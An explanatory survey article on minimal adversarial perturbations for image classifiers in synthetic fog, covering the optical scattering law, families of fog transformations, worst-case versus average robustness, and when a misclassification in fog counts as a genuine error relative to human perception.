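# Minimal adversarial perturbations under fog and other physically motivated image transformations

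## Images, classifiers and adversarial examples

A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an input that changes a machine-learning classifier's output. Most of the research concerns images, and most of it lets every pixel change independently, which usually produces faint noise that people cannot see. Fog washes out the whole image, so people notice it at once, but they can still recognise what the image shows until the fog becomes too thick. A classifier may misclassify the image well before then. Finding the least fog that causes an error requires a few ideas from the wider study of adversarial examples.

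### From pictures to scores

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. In *DeepCert*, a study of networks in haze, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) used 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures of German speed-limit signs. Each picture has 3,072 numbers, so it is a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions, inside the box where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. Lightening one pixel a little moves the point a short way along one or more axes.

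A classifier is a function that takes x and returns one score for each label it knows. Its answer, written k(x) here, is the label with the highest score. The margin compares the correct label with its best rival:

margin(x) = score of the correct label − highest score of any other label

Suppose that, for a clear picture of a 30 km/h sign, a network assigns a score of 4.1 to "30", 2.6 to "50" and less to every other class. The margin is 1.5. If haze changes the first two scores to 2.0 and 2.2, the margin falls to −0.2 and the network classifies the sign as "50".

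Between the images that a network labels "30" and those that it labels "50" lies a decision boundary. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines it as the set of points at which two labels tie for the highest score. For an image that starts out correctly labelled, the part that matters is where the correct label is one of the two in the tie, which is where the margin is zero. (Two wrong labels can tie as well, but by then the margin is already negative.)

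### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, labelled correctly, and computed changes to them that were hardly visible. AlexNet then labelled several unrelated photographs "ostrich". The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On a small network for handwritten digits, computed changes averaging 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every image, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images.

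Definitions have varied since. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, require that the classifier give the altered image a different label and that the altered image look similar to the original. They concede that nobody has a precise account of "looks similar", and that researchers have mostly settled for a small difference in pixel values. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, drop the similarity requirement and count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. They also distinguish changes that a viewer could not detect even when comparing the image with the original from "content-preserving" changes, which may be obvious as long as the subject stays the same.

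Fog is a content-preserving change. It visibly alters an image of a road, but a driver would steer the same way with or without it. This is roughly the test that Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) call "task-perceptual similarity" in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*. A person doing the task should give the same answer for the altered image as for the original. A foggy image is therefore adversarial if a person still reads it correctly but the classifier no longer does.

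### The smallest change

Many changes will fool a given network on a given image. To ask for the smallest, write the altered image as x + r, where r lists the amount added to each pixel, and solve:

minimise the size of r, subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is an early statement of the problem in this form. Szegedy and colleagues had already posed a similar problem, in which the attacker also chooses the wrong label that the network must give. They also required every pixel of x + r to stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image.

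"Size" needs a definition, and the usual choice is a pixel norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square every entry of r, add up the squares and take the root. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry, ignoring its sign. Take a grey image of three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.6), and two possible changes:

| Change | Altered image | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = (0.3, 0, −0.4) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
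| s = (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.8, 0.9) | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The perturbation r is smaller in the ℓ2 norm, but s is smaller in the ℓ∞ norm, so "the smallest perturbation" is meaningful only once a measure is specified. Neither norm reflects the fact that s brightens every pixel equally, preserving the differences between pixels, while r turns the brightest pixel into the darkest. This distinction will matter a good deal for fog.

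The smallest adversarial perturbation can be computed exactly for a linear classifier with two labels. If the difference between the labels' scores is w·x + b, the decision boundary is flat, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the smallest ℓ2 change that reaches it is perpendicular to the boundary and has length |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. This length is the margin divided by the steepness of the score difference, so a network can classify an input with a large margin even when the input is close to the boundary, if its scores change steeply enough.

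Deep networks have curved boundaries, and for most of them the smallest adversarial perturbation can't in practice be computed exactly. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes the problem as non-convex and NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general, and warns that attacks sometimes drastically overestimate the minimum. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the boundary of that approximation and repeats. Its inventors acknowledge that it may miss the true minimum. On GoogLeNet, a network for ordinary photographs, it found fooling changes whose ℓ2 length averaged 0.19% of the image's own. The fast gradient sign method, a cruder, single-step attack, needed 4.7% on the same network.

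The network was equally robust in both tests, but the cruder attack gave a worse estimate of the minimum change needed to fool it. Any successful attack proves that the minimum is no larger than the change it used, but doesn't show how much smaller it might be. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested 102 attack implementations on the same models and kept, for each image, the smallest change any of them found that fooled the model. Even that pooled figure is only the best estimate so far, because establishing a lower limit requires a proof.

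The search method depends on what the searcher can access. In a white-box search, the searcher has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the scores. In a black-box search, the searcher can only submit images and read the network's outputs. These may be full scores or only the final label, a harder case that NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls decision-based.

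### Replacing x + r by a transformation

Adding r pixel by pixel is an awkward way to describe fog. It is more natural to write the altered image as T(x, θ), where T is a rule for drawing fog on a picture and θ stands for its settings, such as density, colour and spatial pattern. Machiraju and Balasubramanian make this move for fog, and Engstrom and colleagues make it for rotations and shifts, where θ is an angle and two distances. The problem becomes:

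minimise the size of θ, subject to k(T(x, θ)) ≠ k(x)

with θ = 0 standing for the clear picture.

The new problem resembles the old one but has a different geometry. When r is free, the candidates within a given distance of x fill a ball (for the ℓ∞ norm, a cube) with as many dimensions as the image has numbers, 3,072 for a small traffic sign. When only the density of a uniform fog can vary, the candidates form a curve from the clear picture to a uniform image in the fog's colour. A second setting, such as the fog's brightness, widens the curve into a surface. Letting the pattern vary adds more dimensions, sometimes many, but the image must still be one that the fog rule can produce. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) treats an intermediate case, in which r may be anything within a chosen flat slice of the space. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017)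 uses an algorithm called ManiFool, which moves towards the decision boundary while staying on the curved surface of geometrically transformed images.

Every foggy image that fools the network is also x + r for some r, so the smallest fog that fools it, measured by a pixel norm, is at least as large as the smallest change of any kind that does. In practice it is usually far larger, because the nearest part of the boundary lies in a direction that fog cannot produce. Paterson and colleagues computed both minimums for the same pictures. For one sign and one small network, a change of 0.002 in ℓ∞ norm was enough, whereas uniform haze had to replace 62.3% of each pixel's value with the haze colour. The figures are in different units, but haze that thick changes any pixel not already close to the haze colour by much more than 0.002.

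The two measures can also rank networks differently for robustness. A second network needed an ℓ∞ change of 0.006 to misclassify the same sign, three times as much as the first, but it failed at a haze density of 0.525, lower than for the first network. Choosing between them by pixel norm would therefore favor the one less robust to haze. This comparison covers one image and two small networks, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often it does.

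It is also possible that no amount of fog will change the label, since a small enough curve may never meet the decision boundary. The two convolutional networks in *DeepCert* labelled a blank sheet of haze as one particular speed sign. Pictures of that sign were largely immune to haze, because thickening it only brought them closer to an image with the same label.

Which fog counts as the smallest may depend on how its size is measured. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a slight rotation looks like almost nothing to a person but can still be a large change in pixel norm, because so many pixels take new values. Much the same is true of thin fog. One can measure its size by the density setting, by a pixel norm, or by an index meant to follow human perception, such as SSIM or LPIPS.

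### Average fog, worst fog and least fog

Studies of classifiers in fog tend to report a single number for robustness, and these numbers answer different questions.

Some studies measure average accuracy in random fog. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set in which a standard graphics algorithm draws a different random fog cloud over each photograph, at five levels of severity. A network's score is its error over all five levels, as a percentage of AlexNet's error. The algorithm does not tune the fog to the network, so the test estimates how often a network will be wrong in random fog.

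Other studies fix a limit on the fog's strength and then search for the settings that harm the network most. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tuned the internal parameters of the same fog-drawing algorithm against the classifier. They report that random fog had little effect, while tuned fog produced confident errors. Engstrom and colleagues found a large gap of this kind with rotations and shifts. Networks coped reasonably with random ones, but when the researchers tried every combination on a grid and kept the worst for each image, accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, fell from 93% to 3%.

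A network that does well in random fog may not do well in fog tuned to fool it. In ImageNet-C's random fog, where lower scores are better, ResNet-50 scored 66, ahead of the smaller ResNet-18 at 78 and the much smaller SqueezeNet at 97. In Kang and colleagues' tuned fog, where higher scores are better, ResNet-50 scored 15.8, behind the other two at 20.3 and 20.1. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of labels and different scoring, but it suggests that robustness to one kind of fog is not a reliable measure of robustness to the other.

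Most published fog attacks belong with the worst-case studies. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents FogFool, which shapes fog over satellite photographs to maximize the network's error. FogFool made networks give a chosen wrong label on up to 99.93% of images, but this result does not show whether half as much fog would have been enough.

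That requires finding, for each image, the least fog that fools the network. These minimums also give the worst-case accuracy. As Cinà and colleagues make explicit for attacks in general, accuracy under the worst change within a limit is the share of images whose minimum lies above that limit. Suppose five images, all classified correctly when clear, have minimum fooling densities of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Then worst-case accuracy with densities up to 0.4 is three in five, and the same minimums give the accuracy for any other limit. Recovering the minimums from worst-case tests is harder, because a test with a limit of 0.4 shows only whether each image's minimum is above 0.4, so many such tests are needed. If the search for the minimums was poor, they come out too high, and the network looks safer than it is at every limit.

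Average accuracy gives only a one-sided bound on the other two. If a network is wrong 10% of the time in random fog of density up to 0.4, then for at least 10% of the pictures, and possibly all of them, some fog in that range causes an error.

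## How fog is written as an image transformation

Most methods for adding fog to an image are based on an optical law named after the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder. Fog droplets remove some of the light travelling from an object to the camera and add light from elsewhere. The law combines these effects to calculate each pixel's brightness in fog from its brightness in clear air.

### The scattering law

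Follow the light from one object along a straight line to the camera. Over a short stretch of length Δs, droplets scatter a fraction βΔs of that light out of the line. The scattering coefficient β measures how thick the fog is, per metre. The sky also lights the droplets from all around, and they scatter some of its light into the line. Write A, the airlight, for the brightness at which the gain and the loss would balance. Over the stretch, the brightness L then changes by

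ΔL = −βLΔs + βAΔs = β(A − L)Δs

The light therefore drifts towards A, quickly while the gap is large and slowly once it is small, much as hot coffee cools to the temperature of the room. Over a distance d the gap shrinks by a factor of exp(−βd). If the object has brightness J in clear air, the camera receives

observed = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here t is the transmission, the share of the object's light that gets through. The derivation assumes that the fog is equally dense along the whole line of sight, that A is the same everywhere, and that light scattered out of the line of sight is never scattered back into it.

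Meteorologists usually describe fog by its visibility V, the distance at which t falls to 5%. Solving exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives V = 2.996/β, or about 3/β. In the United States, air counts as foggy only if visibility is below 1 km, so β must be at least 0.003 per metre, as Mohamed and Huang (2026) point out in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. In *SynFog*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024) rendered each street scene with β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which give visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 m.

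A coefficient of 0.03 gives a visibility of about 100 m. With an airlight of 0.9, fog of that density has the following effect on three pixels:

| Distance | Transmission | Clear value 0.2 | Clear value 0.6 | Clear value 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

A pixel that already matches the airlight does not change. For two objects at the same distance, the airlight terms cancel, so fog multiplies the difference between their pixel values by t. The 0.2 and 0.6 pixels differ by 0.4 in clear air, by 0.30 at 10 m and by 0.09 at 50 m.

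Fog can reverse which of two objects is brighter if they are at different distances. A grey post with brightness 0.5 at 10 m rises to 0.60, while a darker wall with brightness 0.3 at 50 m rises to 0.77.

### Uniform haze

When everything in the picture is about equally far away, t is a single number. Writing ε for 1 − t and C for the colour of the airlight turns the law into

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, with ε = 1 − exp(−βd)

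This is the uniform haze that Paterson and colleagues applied to traffic signs. It assumes constant depth, which is a good approximation for a sign that fills the frame but not for a street. Uniform haze can never make the darker of two pixels the brighter one, because it shrinks every difference in brightness by the same factor.

The fog density ε depends on both the fog and the distance to the object. For the fog in the table, ε is 0.26 at 10 m and 0.78 at 50 m. The formula βd = −ln(1 − ε) converts fooling thresholds into visibility. The two *DeepCert* networks' thresholds of 0.623 and 0.525 correspond to visibilities of about three and four times the distance to the sign. If the sign is 20 m away, the first network fails when visibility drops to about 61 m and the second at about 80 m.

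These figures are rough. Paterson and colleagues describe ε only as a "proxy" for density and say that realistic haze requires more complex models. Their formula also mixes stored pixel values, whereas the law applies to amounts of light. Most cameras apply gamma correction, which raises the amount of light to a power before storing it. With the common exponent of 1/2.2, the law changes a stored value of 0.2 to 0.51 at 10 m in the table's fog, not the 0.38 that the formula gives. Real fog can therefore be less dense and still produce the same stored value, so the two networks might fail at somewhat longer visibilities than calculated.

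### Where depth and airlight come from

Adding fog to a photograph of a street requires a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not record. Programs that draw fog have to estimate these distances, and any errors affect how the fog looks. Mohamed and Huang compared two estimators. Marigold-DC, which fills the gaps between a laser scanner's measurements, had a root-mean-square error of 1.9 m within the scanner's range, but it placed the sky only 40 to 50 m away. At a visibility of 150 m, about 40% of the light from something 45 m away still gets through, so a blue sky would stay visible behind a greyed-out road. They chose Depth Pro, which works from the photograph alone. Its error was about twice as large, at 3.9 m, but it placed the sky kilometres away, far enough for the fog to hide it.

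*Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids the problem by adding fog to computer-generated street images, where the exact depth of every pixel is known.

A common method copies the airlight from a pixel that appears to be sky. Under a cloudless sky this produces bluish fog, a failure that the 2019 study illustrates. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which describes the widely used Foggy Cityscapes pictures, reports that the method sometimes picks a pixel outside the sky, which gives a physically invalid airlight. In sunny scenes, the formula fades sharp shadows but can't remove them, and the results did not look much like real fog. The paper's best pictures therefore come only from overcast scenes in which the chosen pixel was sky.

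Real fog is almost grey, because its droplets are large enough to scatter all visible colours about equally. Mohamed and Huang checked this on more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog. In one collection, the airlight averaged about 0.64 in all three colour channels. In another, it averaged about 0.85 in red and green and 0.88 in blue. They now force the airlight to be grey and keep its brightness roughly within the range of these averages.

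The range of airlight values is wide enough to affect a fooling threshold. Fog with an airlight of 0.64 darkens a pale sign with a brightness of 0.8, while fog with an airlight of 0.9 brightens it, so a threshold computed for white fog may not hold for grey fog.

### Richer families of fog

It is useful to count the free settings in a family of fog transformations because more settings give a search more ways to fool a network. If a larger family contains a smaller one and size is measured the same way in both, the smallest fog that fools the network in the larger family is no larger than the smallest in the smaller family.

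Homogeneous fog with a depth map has two parameters, the scattering coefficient and a grey airlight, because the depth map is fixed for each picture. *AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses this family as the simpler of its two. It takes depth from MiDaS, a network that estimates the relative distances of objects but not their distances in metres. Its scattering coefficient is therefore not measured per metre and cannot be converted into visibility.

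Gao and colleagues' richer family lets both the coefficient and the airlight vary from pixel to pixel, since real fog is patchy and sunlight uneven. One coefficient per pixel is enough even if the fog also varies along the line of sight, because transmission depends only on the total amount of fog between object and camera. With two values per pixel, a 224 by 224 image has 100,352 settings. Choosing them all independently produces noise rather than fog, so Gao and colleagues blur both maps until neighbouring pixels have similar values. This greatly reduces the number of settings that can vary independently, by an amount that depends on the width of the blur.

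Fractal fog draws a cloudy pattern directly, without using depth. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich used the diamond-square algorithm, which starts with random values at the corners of a square and sets the centre to their average plus a random amount. It then does the same for the midpoints of the sides and repeats the procedure on progressively smaller squares, using smaller random amounts each time. This produces large soft patches with finer wisps inside them. Each point of the map uses its own random number, so a map of 256 by 256 points uses about 65,000.

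FogFool, the attack on satellite photographs, starts from another standard pattern, Perlin noise. The method lays a grid over the image and gives each grid point a random direction. Each pixel's value follows from the directions at the four grid points around it, with a smooth curve blending them. Zhuang and colleagues add up six such layers, each with twice the detail and half the strength of the one before. This sum is only the starting point, however. FogFool then adjusts the fog mask M at every pixel and in every colour channel, which for a 224-by-224 colour picture makes 150,528 settings, with a light blur after each step. At its default strength, the foggy image is

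x′ = 0.4x + 0.6F, where F = 0.8M + 0.2

In terms of the scattering law, FogFool's fog has a transmission of 0.4 everywhere, and only the airlight varies. Constant transmission suits uniform fog seen from a satellite, since everything on the ground is about equally far from the camera. But patchy fog would let more of the ground show through where it is thin, and FogFool's fog does not. The three colour channels can also vary separately, which allows tinted patterns that grey droplets would not produce.

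A trained network can also add the fog. Machiraju and Balasubramanian used CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate between two collections of pictures without needing the same scene in both. Their collections were sunny driving footage and about 3,700 photographs taken in fog in and around Zurich. One network adds fog and another removes it, and training penalises them when a picture passed through both does not closely match the original. Two more networks learn to tell translated pictures from genuine ones, which pushes the translations towards realism. Training also adjusts the fog-adding network's millions of weights so that the fog causes a steering network to make errors. Once trained, the fog-adding network produces exactly one foggy version of each photograph, with no setting for density.

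Machiraju and Balasubramanian prefer this approach because a hand-built formula limits fog to the textures and brightness its designers expected. Gao and colleagues rejected it because nobody can adjust the fog during an attack. Their objection matters more for minimal perturbations, because finding the smallest amount of fog that fools a classifier requires a way to vary the fog's strength. One could still rank the finished images by a pixel norm, but that would not find the threshold.

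The last family has a single dial and no formula for fog. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, rendered the same view of a road twice in the driving simulator CARLA, once in clear air and once in fog, and blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

Uniform haze has the same form, with a solid colour in place of the foggy render. Changing s moves the image along a straight line in image space, which suits the proofs about steering that the researchers wanted.

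The drawback is that intermediate values of s produce a double exposure of the clear and foggy images rather than a thinner fog. Suppose the full-strength render follows the scattering law with a coefficient of 0.03. At s = 0.5, the blend lets through 87% of the light from an object 10 m away. A real fog that matched the blend at 10 m would let through 50% of the light from an object at 50 m, whereas the blend lets through 61%. At this setting, the blend never blocks more than half of an object's light, however distant the object, while any real fog completely hides objects that are far enough away.

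### Three meanings of "physical"

Papers describe many of these families as physical or physically plausible, but in different senses. For simulated fog, the description can mean that an equation for the behaviour of light produces it, that people accept it as fog, or that real fog could produce the same image on a camera's sensor.

A transformation can have one of these properties without another. Fog added by formula to a photo of a sunny street is derived from optics, but the street's shadows can make the image look wrong. FogFool's patterns are meant to look like fog, and Zhuang and colleagues call them "physically plausible", but no equation for light determines where the patches go. *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026) uses real fog, which a theatrical fog machine pumps into a small acrylic box, but it uses the scattering law only as "physical motivation" and does not estimate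 the fog's coefficient.

| Family | Free settings | Derived from optics | Plausible to the eye | Producible in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform haze | 1, plus 3 if the colour is free | Yes, at constant depth | For a flat subject such as a sign | Approximately, for a flat subject |
| Homogeneous fog with depth | 2 | Yes | Usually, if the scene is overcast and the depth is right | Approximately, in daylight |
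| Smoothly varying fog | 2 per pixel before blurring | At each pixel, but the pattern is free | Mostly | Some patterns |
| Diamond-square fog | About 1 per point of the map | No | Broadly | Unknown |
| Perlin fog with a free mask | 3 per pixel, lightly blurred | No | Broadly | Doubtful for tinted patterns |
| Trained translation network | None after training | No | This is the aim of the training | Unknown |
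| Blend of two renders | 1 per view | Only as far as the renderer is | At full strength | At full strength, if the renderer is accurate |

The entries on appearance are the least certain. Gao and colleagues and Zhuang and colleagues judged the look of their fog mainly by inspecting examples themselves. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 non-experts pairs of synthetic foggy pictures, matched for visibility, and asked which was more realistic. The participants chose Mohamed and Huang's fog over that of an earlier dataset, Multifog KITTI, in 93% of 440 comparisons. The two methods use the same scattering law but differ in their depth maps and airlight, so the law alone does not guarantee a realistic picture.

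Testing whether a car is safe in ordinary weather requires fogs that occur in that weather. An attacker must be able to produce a specific fog on demand, which is a much stronger requirement. A fog machine can fill a box, but nobody could hold a fog pattern with thousands of tuned values in place over a town while a satellite passes.

The scattering coefficient β and the path length d enter the scattering law only as the product βd, so fog in a small chamber must be much thicker than outdoor fog to have the same effect. The box in the fog-chamber study is 11.4 cm deep. To halve the light across it, β must be about 6 per metre, which outdoors would mean a visibility of half a metre.

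### Formula fog against rendered and real fog

Ghalan and colleagues tried the scattering law before turning to blended renders. They drew fog with the formula and compared it with CARLA's own fog in the road area of the image. The formula accounted for about 85% of the variation in the rendered pixels (R² = 0.848), but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula fog than to the rendered fog, so they abandoned the formula. Formulas for darkness at night failed in the same way.

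A likely reason is that R² weights errors at all pixels equally, while a network is more sensitive to some pixels than to others. For small differences, the change in a network's output is roughly the sum, over all pixels, of the difference at each pixel times the output's sensitivity to that pixel. If the 15% of the variation that the formula misses lies along the directions to which the output is most sensitive, it can change the output more than the 85% that the formula captures.

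A fooling threshold computed on formula fog therefore depends on both the network and the formula. In this case the network would probably look too fragile, since overreacting to formula fog should make it fail at a lower density. Another network might underreact and look too robust. Ghalan and colleagues do not say how large the overreaction was, and they studied small networks that output a steering angle rather than a label, so their result cannot be used to correct thresholds for classifiers. It does show that similar pixels are not enough to make a threshold trustworthy. One would also have to compare the network's outputs, such as its margins, on both kinds of fog at matching densities.

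CARLA's fog is also simulated, by a game engine, so the test doesn't show whether it or the formula fog is closer to real fog. Xie and colleagues tested formula fog against real mist. They filled a glass chamber 1.5 m long with water mist, measured its density with a laser, and photographed a chart of 24 colours once a second as the mist cleared. They also built a virtual copy of the chamber and simulated the same densities by volumetric path tracing, which follows light as it scatters repeatedly between droplets, objects and lamps. As the mist thickened, the path-traced colours followed the trend of the real photographs in every channel, but the colours from the scattering law did not.

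The chamber was a hard test for the law, however, because the researchers lined it with black cloth and lit it with lamps at the sides to imitate night, whereas the law assumes even light from the sky. Its failure there is weak evidence about overcast daylight, which most formula fog is meant to imitate. The researchers also object that the formula leaves out the camera and the light that objects reflect into the fog, and both objections do apply by day. Real fog reduces contrast but not the sensor's random noise, so the noise stands out more once software restores the contrast. Formula fog added to a fog-free photograph fades the original noise along with everything else.

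Comparisons with outdoor photographs are less direct, because they mostly test whether training on artificial fog helps in real fog. Mohamed and Huang trained object detectors, which locate cars, pedestrians and cyclists, on clear pictures or on the same pictures with formula fog, then tested them on 1,140 photographs of real fog. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detectors trained on clear pictures scored 0.065, those trained on fog of one density 0.063, and those trained on mixed densities 0.059. A repeat with Multifog KITTI gave 0.060 whether or not the training pictures had fog. Training on formula fog should have helped if it resembled real fog in the ways that matter to a detector. However, the scores are all so low that differences in cameras and places may have hidden any effect of the fog.

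The same study found that people's judgement of realism was a poor guide to how useful a picture was for training a network. Mohamed and Huang gave both fog programs the same depth estimates, then trained detectors first on one program's fog and then on real fog. Detectors that started with the fog people had found less realistic did at least as well (0.279 against 0.272, a difference within the noise).

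Xie and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of fog models, using the same computer-generated streets and exact depth for both. They trained a fog-removing network on either formula fog or their path-traced fog, applied it to real foggy photographs, and ran a standard detector on the results. On photographs from Zurich, the detection score was 69.7% with path-traced training and 59.7% with formula training. On a second collection, both gave 55.3%, so the effect of the fog model can depend on which photographs are tested.

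Testing a fooling threshold directly would require pictures of the same scene in clear air and in real fog of known density, and such pairs are scarce. *DRACO-DehazeNet* (Lee, Dam and colleagues, 2024) reports that the large haze collection RESIDE has 110,500 synthetic hazy pictures and 4,807 real ones, while O-HAZE, which pairs real hazy pictures with clear ones, has only 45. Ghalan and colleagues considered ACDC, which matches real photographs in bad weather with clear views of the same streets. They rejected it because the pictures in each pair come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and traffic change along with the weather.

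Xie and colleagues' chamber procedure avoids that difficulty because the camera and the subject stay still while the mist clears and a laser records its density. If the procedure were repeated in daylight instead of lamplight, with a traffic sign instead of the colour chart, a classifier's predictions on the series of photographs would give its fooling threshold in real fog. Running the formula at the same densities would then show how far the computed threshold is from the measured one.

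## When a changed answer in fog is an error

At a fog density of 1, every picture is the same solid colour. A classifier gives them all the same answer, so on a test with equal numbers of ten kinds of sign, it is right about one time in ten, however good it is. It would be odd to call its errors there a defect. A fooling threshold can count against a classifier only after we show that the classifier could have done better.

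Uniform haze with a density below 1 destroys less information than it appears to. Anyone who knows the fog's colour C and density ε can recover the clear picture x from the foggy one x′ using x = (x′ − εC) / (1 − ε). The losses come from rounding and noise. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels. Two greys that differ by 0.4 are 102 levels apart in clear air, about 10 apart at a density of 0.9, and 1 apart at 0.99, where even slight sensor noise hides the difference. Thickening fog therefore removes detail gradually, starting with the faintest.

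### The argument for a fault

The case that a foggy picture exposes a fault in a classifier has three premises:

1. The true answer for the foggy picture is the same as for the clear one.
2. The foggy picture still contains enough evidence for that answer.
3. The classifier answers the clear picture correctly and the foggy one differently.

If all three hold, a better classifier would have classified the foggy picture correctly. If the fog has removed the evidence needed to classify the picture, the changed answer is still wrong, but no classifier could reliably improve on it. If the true answer has changed, the new answer may be correct.

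Running the classifier settles the last premise, but the usual definition of a minimal perturbation covers only half of it. The definition requires only that the answer change, k(T(x, θ)) ≠ k(x), and a change can be a correction. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) distinguish two requirements in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. "Correctness-preservation" requires that accuracy not fall when the pictures change, and checking this takes a true label for every picture. "Prediction-preservation" requires that the answers stay the same, whether right or wrong, so engineers can check it without labels on a system already in use.

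### The same answer to which question?

The first premise corresponds to task-perceptual similarity, Machiraju and Balasubramanian's test of whether people would still give the same answer. Blur, rotation and contrast changes can pass it.

Whether a changed answer in fog is an error depends heavily on the task. People shown the same street in clear air and in fog will give the same answer when asked which way the road bends, but different answers when asked how far they can see or what the weather is like.

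The definition also fails to distinguish the true answer from the answer people give, and the two can differ in thick fog. Fog doesn't change the number on a speed sign, but people's answers help show how much of the sign is still visible. For facts of this kind, the true answer is the same at every density, even at 1, and the only open question is whether the image still contains enough evidence to determine it. Machiraju and Balasubramanian assumed that it did. Their ten participants judged how realistic the fog looked but were never asked which way to steer. They do recognise the danger, warning that a network trained mainly to cause steering errors might produce blank images, which would also cause such errors.

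### How much change people tolerate

If people can still answer correctly from a foggy picture, it must contain enough information to do so. Hu and colleagues turned this idea into a checkable requirement, using judgements from about 2,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Participants saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they contained a car. The researchers altered the pictures in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes of contrast, but not fog. They made 1,000 pictures for each alteration and collected five judgements per picture. No participant saw two versions of the same picture.

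They compared the alterations on one scale using visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives. They defined visual change as Δv = 1 − VIF, and set it to 0 if the change was invisible or improved the picture. They then looked for the value of Δv at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. On ordinary photographs, this limit was 0.84 for frost, 0.77 for contrast and 0.98 for defocus blur.

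The contrast result is probably the closest to fog, because uniform haze lowers contrast and shifts brightness. It also shows how much the limit depends on whether one measures accuracy or consistency. People maintained their accuracy up to a Δv of 0.77, but their answers became significantly less consistent at 0.28. Between those values, people apparently changed about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

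The limits do not carry over to other pictures or tasks either. For frost on the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, the limit was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Telling "30" from "80" takes finer detail than spotting a car, so a limit for speed signs would probably be lower. But a driver approaching a sign sees it for much longer than a fifth of a second, which could raise the limit.

None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but many of the shortfalls were tiny. ResNet-50 correctly classified 99.57% of clear pictures and 99.07% of frosted pictures within the human limit. The researchers collected 5,000 human judgements per alteration, spread over many levels of change, which was probably too few to detect a half-point drop in people's accuracy, so the networks faced a stricter test than the participants did. Larger shortfalls are harder to excuse,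 such as the fall in the RLAT network's accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3% on CIFAR-10 pictures with altered contrast.

All these figures are averages, but a fooling threshold is measured on a single picture. People's average accuracy can hold steady while a few pictures become unreadable, so misreading one picture within the limit doesn't prove that a network is at fault. People and networks also don't necessarily find the same pictures hard. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) found no significant correlation between their errors on distorted images. Some images were easy for people and hard for networks, and others were the reverse. Setting the right human limit for a fooling threshold would require testing people on the same picture in fog.

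*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison with 7,718 participants, 16 categories and 14 alterations, again without fog. No network matched people over the whole range of visual change, but a few did slightly better than people at particular levels. If a network can recognize images that people can't, those images must still contain the evidence needed. Human success is therefore enough to show that the evidence survives, but it isn't required. This matters especially for uniform haze, because software can stretch contrast that is too faint for people to see.

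*Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) points out that people may have seen distorted images before, while a network trained only on clean images has not. This difference arguably makes the comparison unfair to networks and may explain a failure, but it doesn't make a car that relies on the network any safer. Extra training on distorted images helped the networks in *A Study and Comparison*, though they still performed much worse than people.

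### A speed sign that people also misread

Suppose a classifier reads a 30 sign as "80" at a fog density of 0.62, about where one of the *DeepCert* networks failed. If the numeral has a brightness of 0.1 and its background 0.9 in the clear image, the two still differ by 0.30 in the fog. Nobody tested people on those pictures, but anyone who could read the clear version could almost certainly read the foggy one, so the changed answer is the classifier's error.

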